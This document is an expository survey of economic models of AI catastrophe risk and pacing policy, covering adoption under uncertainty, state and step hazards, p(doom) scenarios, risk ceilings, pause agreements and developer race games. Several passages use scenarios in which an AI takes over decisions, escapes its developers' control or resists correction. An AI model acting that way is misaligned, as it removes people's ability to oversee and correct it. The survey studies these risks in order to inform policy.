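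Beliefs improve with time in this model regardless of how much people use AI, so waiting is informative. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a draft of an article that appeared in 2025, Gans asks what happens if people discover harm only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to notice any harm before the second.

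Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 27% chance of being harmful. A benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first. Full adoption loses an expected 0.08 in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can reverse their choice, they keep AI in the second period only if it is safe, which adds an expected 0.73 × 0.9, or 0.66. The total is 0.58, so the planner should adopt at once. A planner who waits learns nothing, so the chance of harm is still 27% in the second period. Adopting then would still lose an expected 0.08 in that period, so the planner never adopts and gets zero.

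Suppose instead that a laboratory can settle the question during the first period. Waiting then gives the full 0.66 and avoids the early loss, so the planner should wait. The next table gives the best level of first-period adoption in each case, along with the results for a more optimistic planner who puts the chance of harm at 20%.

| How the planner learns | Can adoption be reversed? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
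|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 45% |

(These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's draft, because two of its printed formulas contain slips in algebra. With reversible adoption and learning through use, for instance, full adoption is best up to a 39% chance of harm, but the printed formula gives 61%.)

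Acemoglu and Lensman's advice corresponds to the third row. With the same beliefs, damage and irreversibility, learning through use calls for substantial adoption straight away. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and buildings, but less well where harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless until millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this objection, arguing that society can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also list learning from early adoption as a subject for future work.

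Learning about AI's harms through use makes sense only if society can survive those harms. Gans considers harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument doesn't extend to extinction, where the first clear signal could be the catastrophe itself. A compromise is to test on a small scale. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it.

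### State hazard and step hazard

Waiting is safe in both learning models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster damages only the sectors that have switched to the new technology, and in Gans's, society suffers no harm from AI it hasn't adopted. But a pause in development leaves existing systems in use, and these may be dangerous too.

The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A state hazard accumulates with time spent at a given level of capability. For instance, if existing AI systems can help someone build a biological weapon, every year brings another chance that someone will. A step hazard accumulates with each advance in capability. One example is the chance that the first system of a new generation escapes its developers' control.

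The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner work with a hazard of the first kind in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give its formula as

m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

where m̃ is a constant, C is consumption and x is the share of output that society consumes instead of giving it up for safety. The exponents ε and β set how strongly each one affects the hazard. If C and x stay fixed, the hazard never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity can escape extinction in this model only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

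The difference between step hazard and state hazard matters for any policy of slowing down. Suppose AI must advance ten steps to reach a level at which good defences end the danger. Each step adds a step hazard of 0.01, and each year on the way adds a state hazard of 0.005. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−total hazard).

| Path | Years | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
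|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step a year | 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13.9% |
| One step every two years | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18.1% |
| The same, with half the hazard per step | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13.9% |
| The same, with both hazards halved | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5% |

Halving the speed doubles the exposure to the state hazard but leaves the total step hazard unchanged, because AI still goes through the same ten steps. Delay without safety work therefore raises the total risk. In this example, the extra decade reduces the total risk only if safety research more than halves the hazard per step, or also makes existing systems safer.

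Measuring risk over too short a period can hide this. In the first ten years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% on the slower path and 13.9% on the faster one, because the slower path climbs only five steps in that time. Over the whole climb, the slower path is more dangerous. Stopping permanently halfway can also add risk. If AI climbs at full speed and stops after five steps, the state hazard keeps accruing, and 20 years after the start the total risk equals that of the whole fast climb. The case for slowing down is stronger if no safe level lies ahead, because going faster would not then bring safety any sooner.

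The distinction also changes what Jones's rule implies. Suppose regulation cuts growth from 10% to 5%. If the risk comes from advances, δ also falls by half, and g/δ is still 10. With logarithmic utility, the planner then stops at the same level of consumption and the same 33% risk, but after 80 years instead of 40. If the risk comes from time spent running AI, δ stays at 1% and the ratio drops to 5, so the planner should stop at once.

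### The scenarios behind p(doom)

People who debate AI risk often state a single probability of catastrophe, p(doom). Growiec and Prettner break it into four parts. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. If it takes over, p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the probability that it is not corrigible, so that its goals go wrong later and it resists correction. Together:

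p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They illustrate the formula with nine scenarios, loosely matched to well-known people's public estimates, and stress that the numbers are their own. The table shows the four possible outcomes for five of these scenarios. "Cornucopia" means a takeover by an AI that stays on humanity's side.

| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | No takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
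|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 10% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 85% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Three of these put p(doom) between 15% and 20%, but their chances of cornucopia range from 6% to 65%. They also imply different policies. Most of the safety comes from keeping people in charge in Machines of Loving Grace, and from getting the AI's goals right in Grok Will Know Better.

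Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner should accept. In their main case, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should build transformative AI only under these conditions:

- If extinction is certain, it comes no earlier than 196 years after the takeover.
- If extinction would come immediately or not at all, its probability is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table of results and the later discussion both have 0.28%.)
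- If there is a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction and AI that is not corrigible would cause extinction after 50 years, the probability that it is not corrigible is below 1.2%.

If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build it.

The 0.28% limit on acceptable risk is far stricter than the 4.9% that Jones's second model allows with growth of 10% and risk aversion of 2. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the bare minimum for survival. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. Changing that value to 6 and keeping the rest of their main case the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their warning against building transformative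 AI therefore depends heavily on this choice of units, which has little to do with AI.

Their case for spending on safety holds up better because it uses logarithmic utility, under which the implied value of a year of life is only about 11. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction and guarantee cornucopia. The planner would accept this sacrifice in large part because the assumed growth of 30% a year soon makes the remaining eighth of consumption enormous by present standards.

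### Who the planner is

All these calculations assume that one decision-maker can choose for everyone. The commentary *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* makes the same assumption and calls it "a big if!" Jones sets aside the question of how anyone could achieve a shutdown, and Gans describes his paper as normative, about what a planner might do.

People also disagree about when to stop, even if they agree on the risk. In Jones's example with risk aversion of 2, a person should want to stop AI once their own consumption reaches 1.57 times today's average. Someone who consumes half the average would want AI to run for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would already want it stopped.

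Acemoglu and Lensman go furthest towards replacing the planner with private firms. In the second half of their paper, firms choose when to adopt the technology and account for only part of the damage they could do. Suppose that in the earlier example, where damage is three times output, a firm would bear damage of only 1.7 times output. It would switch to the technology after about 27 years instead of 35 if the technology improves at 2.6% a year, and after about 33 years instead of 48 if it improves at 3.8%.

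A tax on use can close this gap if the regulator sets each sector's tax equal to the expected damage that firms ignore. A uniform tax delays adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the technology has a record of safety. Either policy needs a regulator that every firm must obey, and rival developers in different countries don't have one.

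Growiec and Prettner accept that no benevolent planner exists. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision under pressure from competitors, and they suspect these people are unusually willing to gamble. In their model, a decision-maker with risk aversion of 1 instead of 1.5 would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction, with everything else as in the main case.

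## Caps, speed limits and risk ceilings

A regulator that cannot choose the pace of AI development directly can charge developers for moving faster or cap their speed. Either method can reach the same result if the regulator knows the developers well, but the results differ if the regulator has misjudged them.

### A charge and a cap

In a simple model, one developer chooses an amount of development x to maximise bx − x²/2, where b measures how profitable development is. One more unit is worth b − x to the developer, so without rules the developer stops at x = b. Suppose b = 2 and the regulator wants x = 1. A cap at 1 achieves this. So does a charge of 1 per unit, because the developer then stops where 2 − x = 1.

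If b turns out to be 3, the cap still gives x = 1, but the charge gives x = 2 because the developer now stops where 3 − x = 1. The cap therefore leaves the cost to the developer uncertain, and the charge, which fixes the cost of each unit, leaves the amount uncertain. Similarly, in the one-variable model, doubling the growth rate r raised A under a penalty but not under a hard limit.

Which mistake does more damage depends on how fast the harm from each further unit rises. Suppose this harm is 1 at x = 1 and rises by m per unit. With b = 3, the best amount is (2 + m)/(1 + m). If m = 0, the best amount is 2. The charge produces exactly that amount, while the cap loses a net benefit of 0.5. If m = 4, the best amount is 1.2, and the cap loses only 0.1 while the charge loses 1.6. The losses are equal at m = 1, where the harm from another unit rises as fast as the developer's own gain from it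 falls.

The economist Martin Weitzman published this comparison of prices and quantities in 1974. It implies that a cap works better when slightly too much development could be disastrous, and a charge works better when each unit does about the same harm as the last. But to set a cap, a regulator has to know roughly where the disastrous level lies, and nobody knows that at first with a new technology.

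### Limits that move as people learn

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a cap that changes as information comes in. A firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. Higher levels benefit society more if the technology is good and harm it more if it is bad. The firm and the regulator learn whether it is good or bad both by doing, because use at a higher level reveals more, and by waiting, because some effects emerge with time whatever the level. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns by waiting, and Gans's learns mainly through use. Koh and Sanguanmoo include both kinds of learning and let them interact, as when a side effect of wide use takes years to appear.

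Waiting can be worthwhile because, as in Gans's case of laboratory tests and irreversible adoption, society can learn whether a technology is good before committing to it. In an invented example with two periods, full deployment gives society 1 per period if the technology is good and −2 if it is bad. The chance that it is good is 70%, and everyone learns the truth before the second period. Ignoring discounting, irreversible deployment at the start is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 per period, or 0.2 in total. Waiting is worth 0.7, since society then deploys the technology only if it is good.

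Without a rule, a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm would instead deploy at once, because it expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 per period from immediate deployment, or 1.1 in total, compared with 0.7 from waiting. The right speed limit here allows no deployment in the first period and full deployment in the second if the news is good.

In the general case, the regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it will know at each date. The firm pays nothing at or below this path and an infinite charge above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

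The first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. The worst case matters because the regulator doesn't know how much the firm will learn or how little it cares about harm. If the firm knows exactly what the regulator knows, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much because a better-informed firm can depart from the path only by going slower. Since the firm is at least as keen on the technology as society is, any news bad enough to slow it down would make society want to slow down too.

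A charge can deter a firm from deploying even when deployment would benefit society. In a version of the example where nobody learns anything by waiting, deploying immediately is the right choice. A charge of 0.45 per period lowers the careless firm's expected gain from 0.55 to 0.10, the same as society's, and the firm still deploys. A firm that already counts all the harm expects to gain 0.10 without the charge and lose 0.35 with it, so it doesn't deploy and society loses the benefit. The speed limit would let either firm deploy.

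In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit is the only rule giving this guarantee that is also time-consistent. A regulator free to rewrite it halfway through could find no replacement that does at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. Other rules can give the same guarantee, for instance by adding payments or charges below the limit, but they are not time-consistent. Time consistency matters because a firm that expects a rewrite may change its behaviour now to influence the new rule.

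The results depend on strong assumptions. There is only one firm, so there is no race. It knows at least as much as the regulator and never breaks the limit. The second theorem also needs a finite number of technology levels. The firm must also give gains at least as much weight relative to harms as society does. In the example, a firm that kept half the gains and bore all the harm would expect to lose 0.25 per period (0.35 − 0.60), so it would never deploy, however good the prospects for society. A cap cannot make it move faster. The regulator cares only about society's welfare, so time-consistency in this sense offers no protection against lobbying.

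The theorems also don't determine how high a regulator should set the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature. They show that their results still hold if delay also gives people time to make a bad technology good, but they leave open how much a month of delay would improve safety.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

That question is central to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model based on proposals that appeared in August and September 2026. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, listed four options for slowing a frontier laboratory in *How to Pace the US Frontier*. In Gan's summary they are:

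- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which all computing power ("compute") serves customers;
- compute floors, which reserve a minimum share for customers (70% in the example) and for published safety research (25%);
- a lag on the models that laboratories use for their own AI research, nine months in the example;
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which third-party assessors would judge.

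Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for safety work. This suggests a different kind of pause, in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety instead of customers. Gan studies this pause alongside the four options and adds a sixth rule, a safety floor, which moves compute from customers to safety without changing how much capability research gets.

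Proposals like these are meant to limit both danger and delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore adds a deadline to the risk ceiling, so that no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

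### How safety research enters the equations

Gan follows one laboratory from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering (F = 0) to the point at which it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (F = 1). The laboratory's compute, K, doubles every six months. It devotes a share x to capability research, a share s to safety research and the rest to customers. Capability grows according to

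dF/dt = φ(F)√(xK)

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. The factor φ(F) rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better models help build the next ones.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = 0.086a[½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

Time is in months. The bracket equals 1 when safety research gets 5% of compute, its usual share. At that share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the laboratory also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The parameter a is the productivity of safety research, which the regulator doesn't know. Gan scales a so that a = 1 matches the AI Futures Project's judgements.

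The hazard depends on both stocks:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt]e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of operating a system at level F, and k is the step hazard of advancing beyond it. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. Knowledge gained early also reduces the hazards of every later system.

At full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. It goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Progress accelerates sharply, and the laboratory passes F = 0.5 only after about 15 months. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

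### Can a regulator promise both?

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 per month, or about 1.6% for each of three frontier companies, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example. Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.84 times before that system arrives.

Learning is fastest when all compute goes to safety. This raises the safety share twentyfold but speeds up learning only 2.74 times, because half of the learning doesn't depend on compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. When a, the productivity of safety research, is 1, each halving takes 2.94 months, and 5.84 halvings take about 17.2 months. The time available is 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. Learning takes proportionally longer if safety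 research is less productive, and it takes more than 30 months if a is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

No schedule can avoid this limit, because it is calculated for a laboratory that does only safety research for the whole 30 months. The table uses the same calculation to give the lowest productivity at which the regulator could possibly keep both promises under other ceilings and delays.

| Ceiling per month | 6 months of delay allowed | 12 months | 24 months |
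|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0246 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.0492 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.0984 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Halving the ceiling requires hazard to halve only once more, which takes about three months of learning at a = 1. A regulator who is unsure about productivity can therefore lower the ceiling a lot if the deadline is loose, but only a little if a rival is close behind.

### Learning first and catching up later

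A real laboratory must also develop the systems, so it can't spend all 30 months on safety. Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay, which comes fairly close to the theoretical limit. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability at F = 0. It then follows the full-speed path one year late.

Catching up takes a smaller share of a laboratory's compute because compute has grown fourfold in the meantime. Capability research that would have needed 50% of the laboratory's compute now needs only 12.5%. The laboratory can use the remaining 87.5% for safety and complete the final system at month 30, just within the deadline.

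The policy needs about 6.8 halvings of hazard, one more than the earlier sum, because the laboratory reaches the final level at full pace and the step hazard there is as large as the state hazard. At a = 0.69, the year of learning supplies 2.8 halvings and the 18 months of development supply 4.0, which is just enough. The regulator can therefore keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69, but not if it is below 0.57. Gan does not determine whether it can keep both at values in between.

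At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Comparing this with the 75% risk at full speed understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% assumes a productivity of a = 1. With the same hazard functions and a productivity of 0.5, full speed would carry a 93.5% risk.

Customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years of services, but only 13% of the value over five years. The five-year loss is small because Gan assumes that compute and quality keep rising, which makes the first two years worth only about 7% of the five-year total at full speed. Customers lose less under other versions of the policy, but those versions require more productive safety research.

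| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Risk when a = 1 | Two-year loss | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

Better evidence about productivity therefore helps customers as well as regulators. Someone who can rule out productivity values below 1 can choose the second version, which costs about two thirds less than the first over five years.

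The policy depends on lessons from weaker systems still applying to stronger ones. If half the knowledge loses its value between F = 0 and F = 1, even the version with the most safety research needs a productivity of 1.07. This is a serious worry because methods that work on today's models may fail on systems that reason differently.

It also affects when to pause. At the start of the full-speed path, an extra month of safety research at the usual share removes 0.119 of later hazard and adds 0.002 from running the existing system. The benefit shrinks as less danger lies ahead and the current system becomes more dangerous, and from month 15.9 an extra month adds more risk than it removes. In Gan's calculations for a 12-month pause, starting immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive, although Amodei's argument that better models make this research far more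 productive seems a reason to wait. If half of the knowledge also fades, the best start moves to month 9.2, but starting immediately only raises the risk from 27% to 30%.

### Monthly risk and total risk

A ceiling on monthly risk limits total risk only loosely. A hazard of 0.0492 per month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for the same period would together create a 59% chance.

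The actual total risk depends on how a laboratory complies. Learn-then-replay meets the ceiling with a total risk of 2% when a = 1. Gan also simulates a laboratory that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute to safety. With the same ceiling and deadline, this plan has a total risk of 64.5% because it spends many months at the highest hazard the rule allows. A 12-month safety pause at the start, followed by the full-speed path, would cut total risk to 15% but break the ceiling near the end, so an assessor who looked only at monthly hazard would reject it and approve the 64.5% plan.

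The next table compares this form of the ceiling with the other five rules. The safety floor causes no delay, and Gan adjusts each of the other rules to cause at most a year's delay. The last column assumes that safety research is a quarter as productive. For that column, Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed still has a 75% risk, and adjusts the rules again to fit the deadline.

| Rule | How it works when a = 1 | Risk when a = 1 | Risk when a = 0.25 |
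|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 7.7% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety | 16.4% | 59.7% |
| Pause, compute to safety | 12 months, from month 1.5 | 20.2% | 54.2% |
| Safety floor | Extra safety compute comes from customers | 45.9% | 67.6% |
| Pause, compute to customers | 12 months, from month 10 | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| Risk ceiling | Slows when the hazard reaches 0.0492 | 64.5% | 99.5% |
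| Lag on research models | Research uses models 21 months old | 68.2% | 87.1% |

The rules that move compute to safety early do best in both columns. The ceiling and the lag slow development mainly near the end, when the existing system is already dangerous and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

As in Weitzman's contrast, compute floors, pauses and lags fix the dates and let the risk vary with productivity, while a ceiling fixes the monthly hazard and lets the dates vary. If Gan keeps the ceiling at 0.0492 and again holds the full-speed risk at 75%, the laboratory needs 25 months of delay at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Either delay would miss the deadline by a wide margin.

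If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise total risk by about 5 percentage points, as delay without safety work did in the ten-step example. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers total risk by about 5 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the laboratory later moves through the dangerous levels faster. This reduction assumes that a faster advance adds no extra danger per step. The AI Futures Project, however, fears that compute left unused during an agreement could cause a dangerously rapid advance once the agreement ends.

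### How much rests on judgement

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's opinion that a regime of independent risk assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The calculation treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute. To reach 40%, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, and Gan defines this rate as a productivity of 1.

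The conclusion is sensitive to that opinion. Refitting with 50% instead of 40%, while keeping the ceiling at 0.0492, raises the minimum learning time from 17.2 months to about 21.7. With 60%, it rises to about 31.5 months, and the ceiling and the deadline cannot both be met even if safety research is exactly as productive as the new fit implies.

The 75% figure is also contested. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting figure leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final system would need only about 3.6 halvings, which would take 10.5 months.

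The argument's logic is more dependable than these numbers. Any ceiling below the hazard of an unprotected final system requires some minimum amount of safety knowledge, and any deadline limits the time for acquiring it. A regulator who can't rule out that safety research is nearly useless therefore can't promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever the true risk. The argument assumes that assessors can measure the hazard and that laboratories obey the rule. It also treats the rival only as a deadline, so the rival doesn't respond to the leader's actions.

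### Whether a fixed cap wears away

A cap's effect can weaken even if the rule does not change. Compute floors, for example, limit capability research to a fixed share of a growing total. With a 7.7% limit, a laboratory uses as much compute for capability research after about 16 months as it used at full speed at the start, and it reaches F = 1 after 30 months. If the rule instead froze capability research at the amount of compute that 7.7% represents on the first day, reaching F = 1 would take about 81 months under the same equations.

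A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a developer could stay under a fixed cap and train a system that today would need 9 times the capped amount on the lowest estimate, or 3,600 times on the highest. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually developers might train dangerous systems on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

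This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast under a cap, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to the switch to transformers, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both grow with scale. If most gains work this way, developers limited to small training runs would miss much of them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models algorithmic progress as dependent on compute, in this case the compute used for experiments, with new ideas becoming harder to find. In such a model, progress slows once experimental compute stops growing, unless AI systems can speed up research without more compute.

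*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) takes a catalogue of past innovations and counts how many of them developers could have produced under various compute caps. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The evidence is mixed on how fast a compute threshold weakens, but it gives little support for setting a threshold and never revising it.

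A complete pause avoids both problems because it holds capability fixed, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that it weakens as compute grows. In the model, two countries agree to stop improving their systems when one is six months ahead, but both keep building data centres. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader then has about half as long to notice and respond, even though the gap between the countries' systems hasn't changed during the pause.

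When there is less time to respond, inspectors must find violations faster. In Gan's example, each country values compliance by both sides at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors detect cheating in time, the result is an open race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. The less time inspectors have, the more each country must spend on monitoring to achieve that chance, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding the race.

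| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring cost per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries no longer gain from keeping the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, and a verified commitment to equal safety research delays it to month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, then from the start it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement is never worthwhile at the original price. The AI Futures Project's separate plan for a US-China agreement includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on compute growth.

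The 18.9-month date follows from payoffs Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from the takeoff scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would therefore rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to resume isn't credible. Cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous but before monitoring becomes too expensive. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the takeoff scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches F = 1 first.

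Gan also repeats the comparison of domestic rules with a rival included. A risk ceiling on the leader lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the follower is ignored, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97% when the follower races at full speed. The leader slows down late, at a high level of capability, and the follower catches up by copying its methods while learning about safety only half as fast. Compute floors that give 5% to capability research and 25% to safety lower the global risk to 41%, because they spread the delay over the whole period and build up safety knowledge from the start. All three global figures assume that the danger from both countries ends once either reaches F = 1.

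## Sanctions and minimum standards among competing developers

In most of Gan's calculations, a laboratory sets its pace alone, and the rival appears only as a deadline. When several developers compete, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, so a rule that restrains one also changes the incentives of the rest. Models of such races usually represent governance as a change in payoffs (a sanction or reward) or as a minimum safety standard.

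### Copying what pays

Evolutionary game theory comes from biology, where strategies that leave more offspring become more common. Applied to companies, it replaces offspring with imitation. Each developer follows a strategy, earns a payoff that depends on whom it competes with, and now and then compares itself with another developer picked at random. A developer with payoff f₁ copies one with payoff f₂ with probability

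1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

where β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer copies a competitor who earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one who earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Developers therefore make mistakes, but on average they move towards what pays.

Let u be the share of developers who skip safety work. In a large population the copying rule gives

du/dt = u(1 − u) × tanh(β(f_U − f_S)/2)

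Here f_U and f_S are the average payoffs of unsafe and safe developers. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as the payoff gap, this is the logistic equation with a growth rate that can be negative. The shares of safe and unsafe developers stay constant when everyone is safe, when everyone is unsafe, or at any mixture where both strategies have the same average payoff.

### Safe and unsafe developers

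*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a race for supremacy in some field of AI. Safe developers need W rounds of work to finish. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, so they need only W/s rounds, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they have gained. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together share it. Developers also earn some income each round, and safety work has a small cost, but in a short race the prize is much larger than both.

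The payoffs are averages per round. With B/W set to 1, and the small items left out, they are:

- Two safe developers get 1/2 each.
- A safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets 0, and the unsafe one gets (1 − p)s.
- Two unsafe developers get (1 − p)s/2 each.

Developers as a group do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer's average payoff is 1/4 and an unsafe developer's is ¾(1 − p)s, so safety spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

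| p | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | One unsafe developer against a safe one | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 1.35 | Unsafe development |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Unsafe development |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.375 | Safety, if fewer than 40% are unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | Safety, if fewer than 82% are unsafe |

Han and colleagues call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe development takes over and leaves the developers better off. A sanction that prevents this counts as over-regulation. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development still wins but leaves everyone worse off, so rules can help. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe development wins without regulation.

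When p is 0.67 or higher, all-safe and all-unsafe are both stable, and which one the industry reaches depends on where it starts. Han and colleagues calculate long-run behaviour in a population of 100 developers who very occasionally try a strategy at random. This population spends most of its time at the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, which is the safe one above p = 0.78, and safety "wins" in that sense. But an industry that is already entirely unsafe at p = 0.9 can stay so for a long time, because a lone safe developer wins nothing and is unlikely to attract imitators.

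Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. In a race among N developers with the same payoffs, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)), while the lower one does not change. For s = 1.5, the zone extends to 0.94 with five developers and 0.98 with ten.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers who play tit for tat, starting safe and then copying their rival's previous move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but here the unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round, and a developer who then only matches its speed never catches up.

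### Whose welfare the thresholds measure

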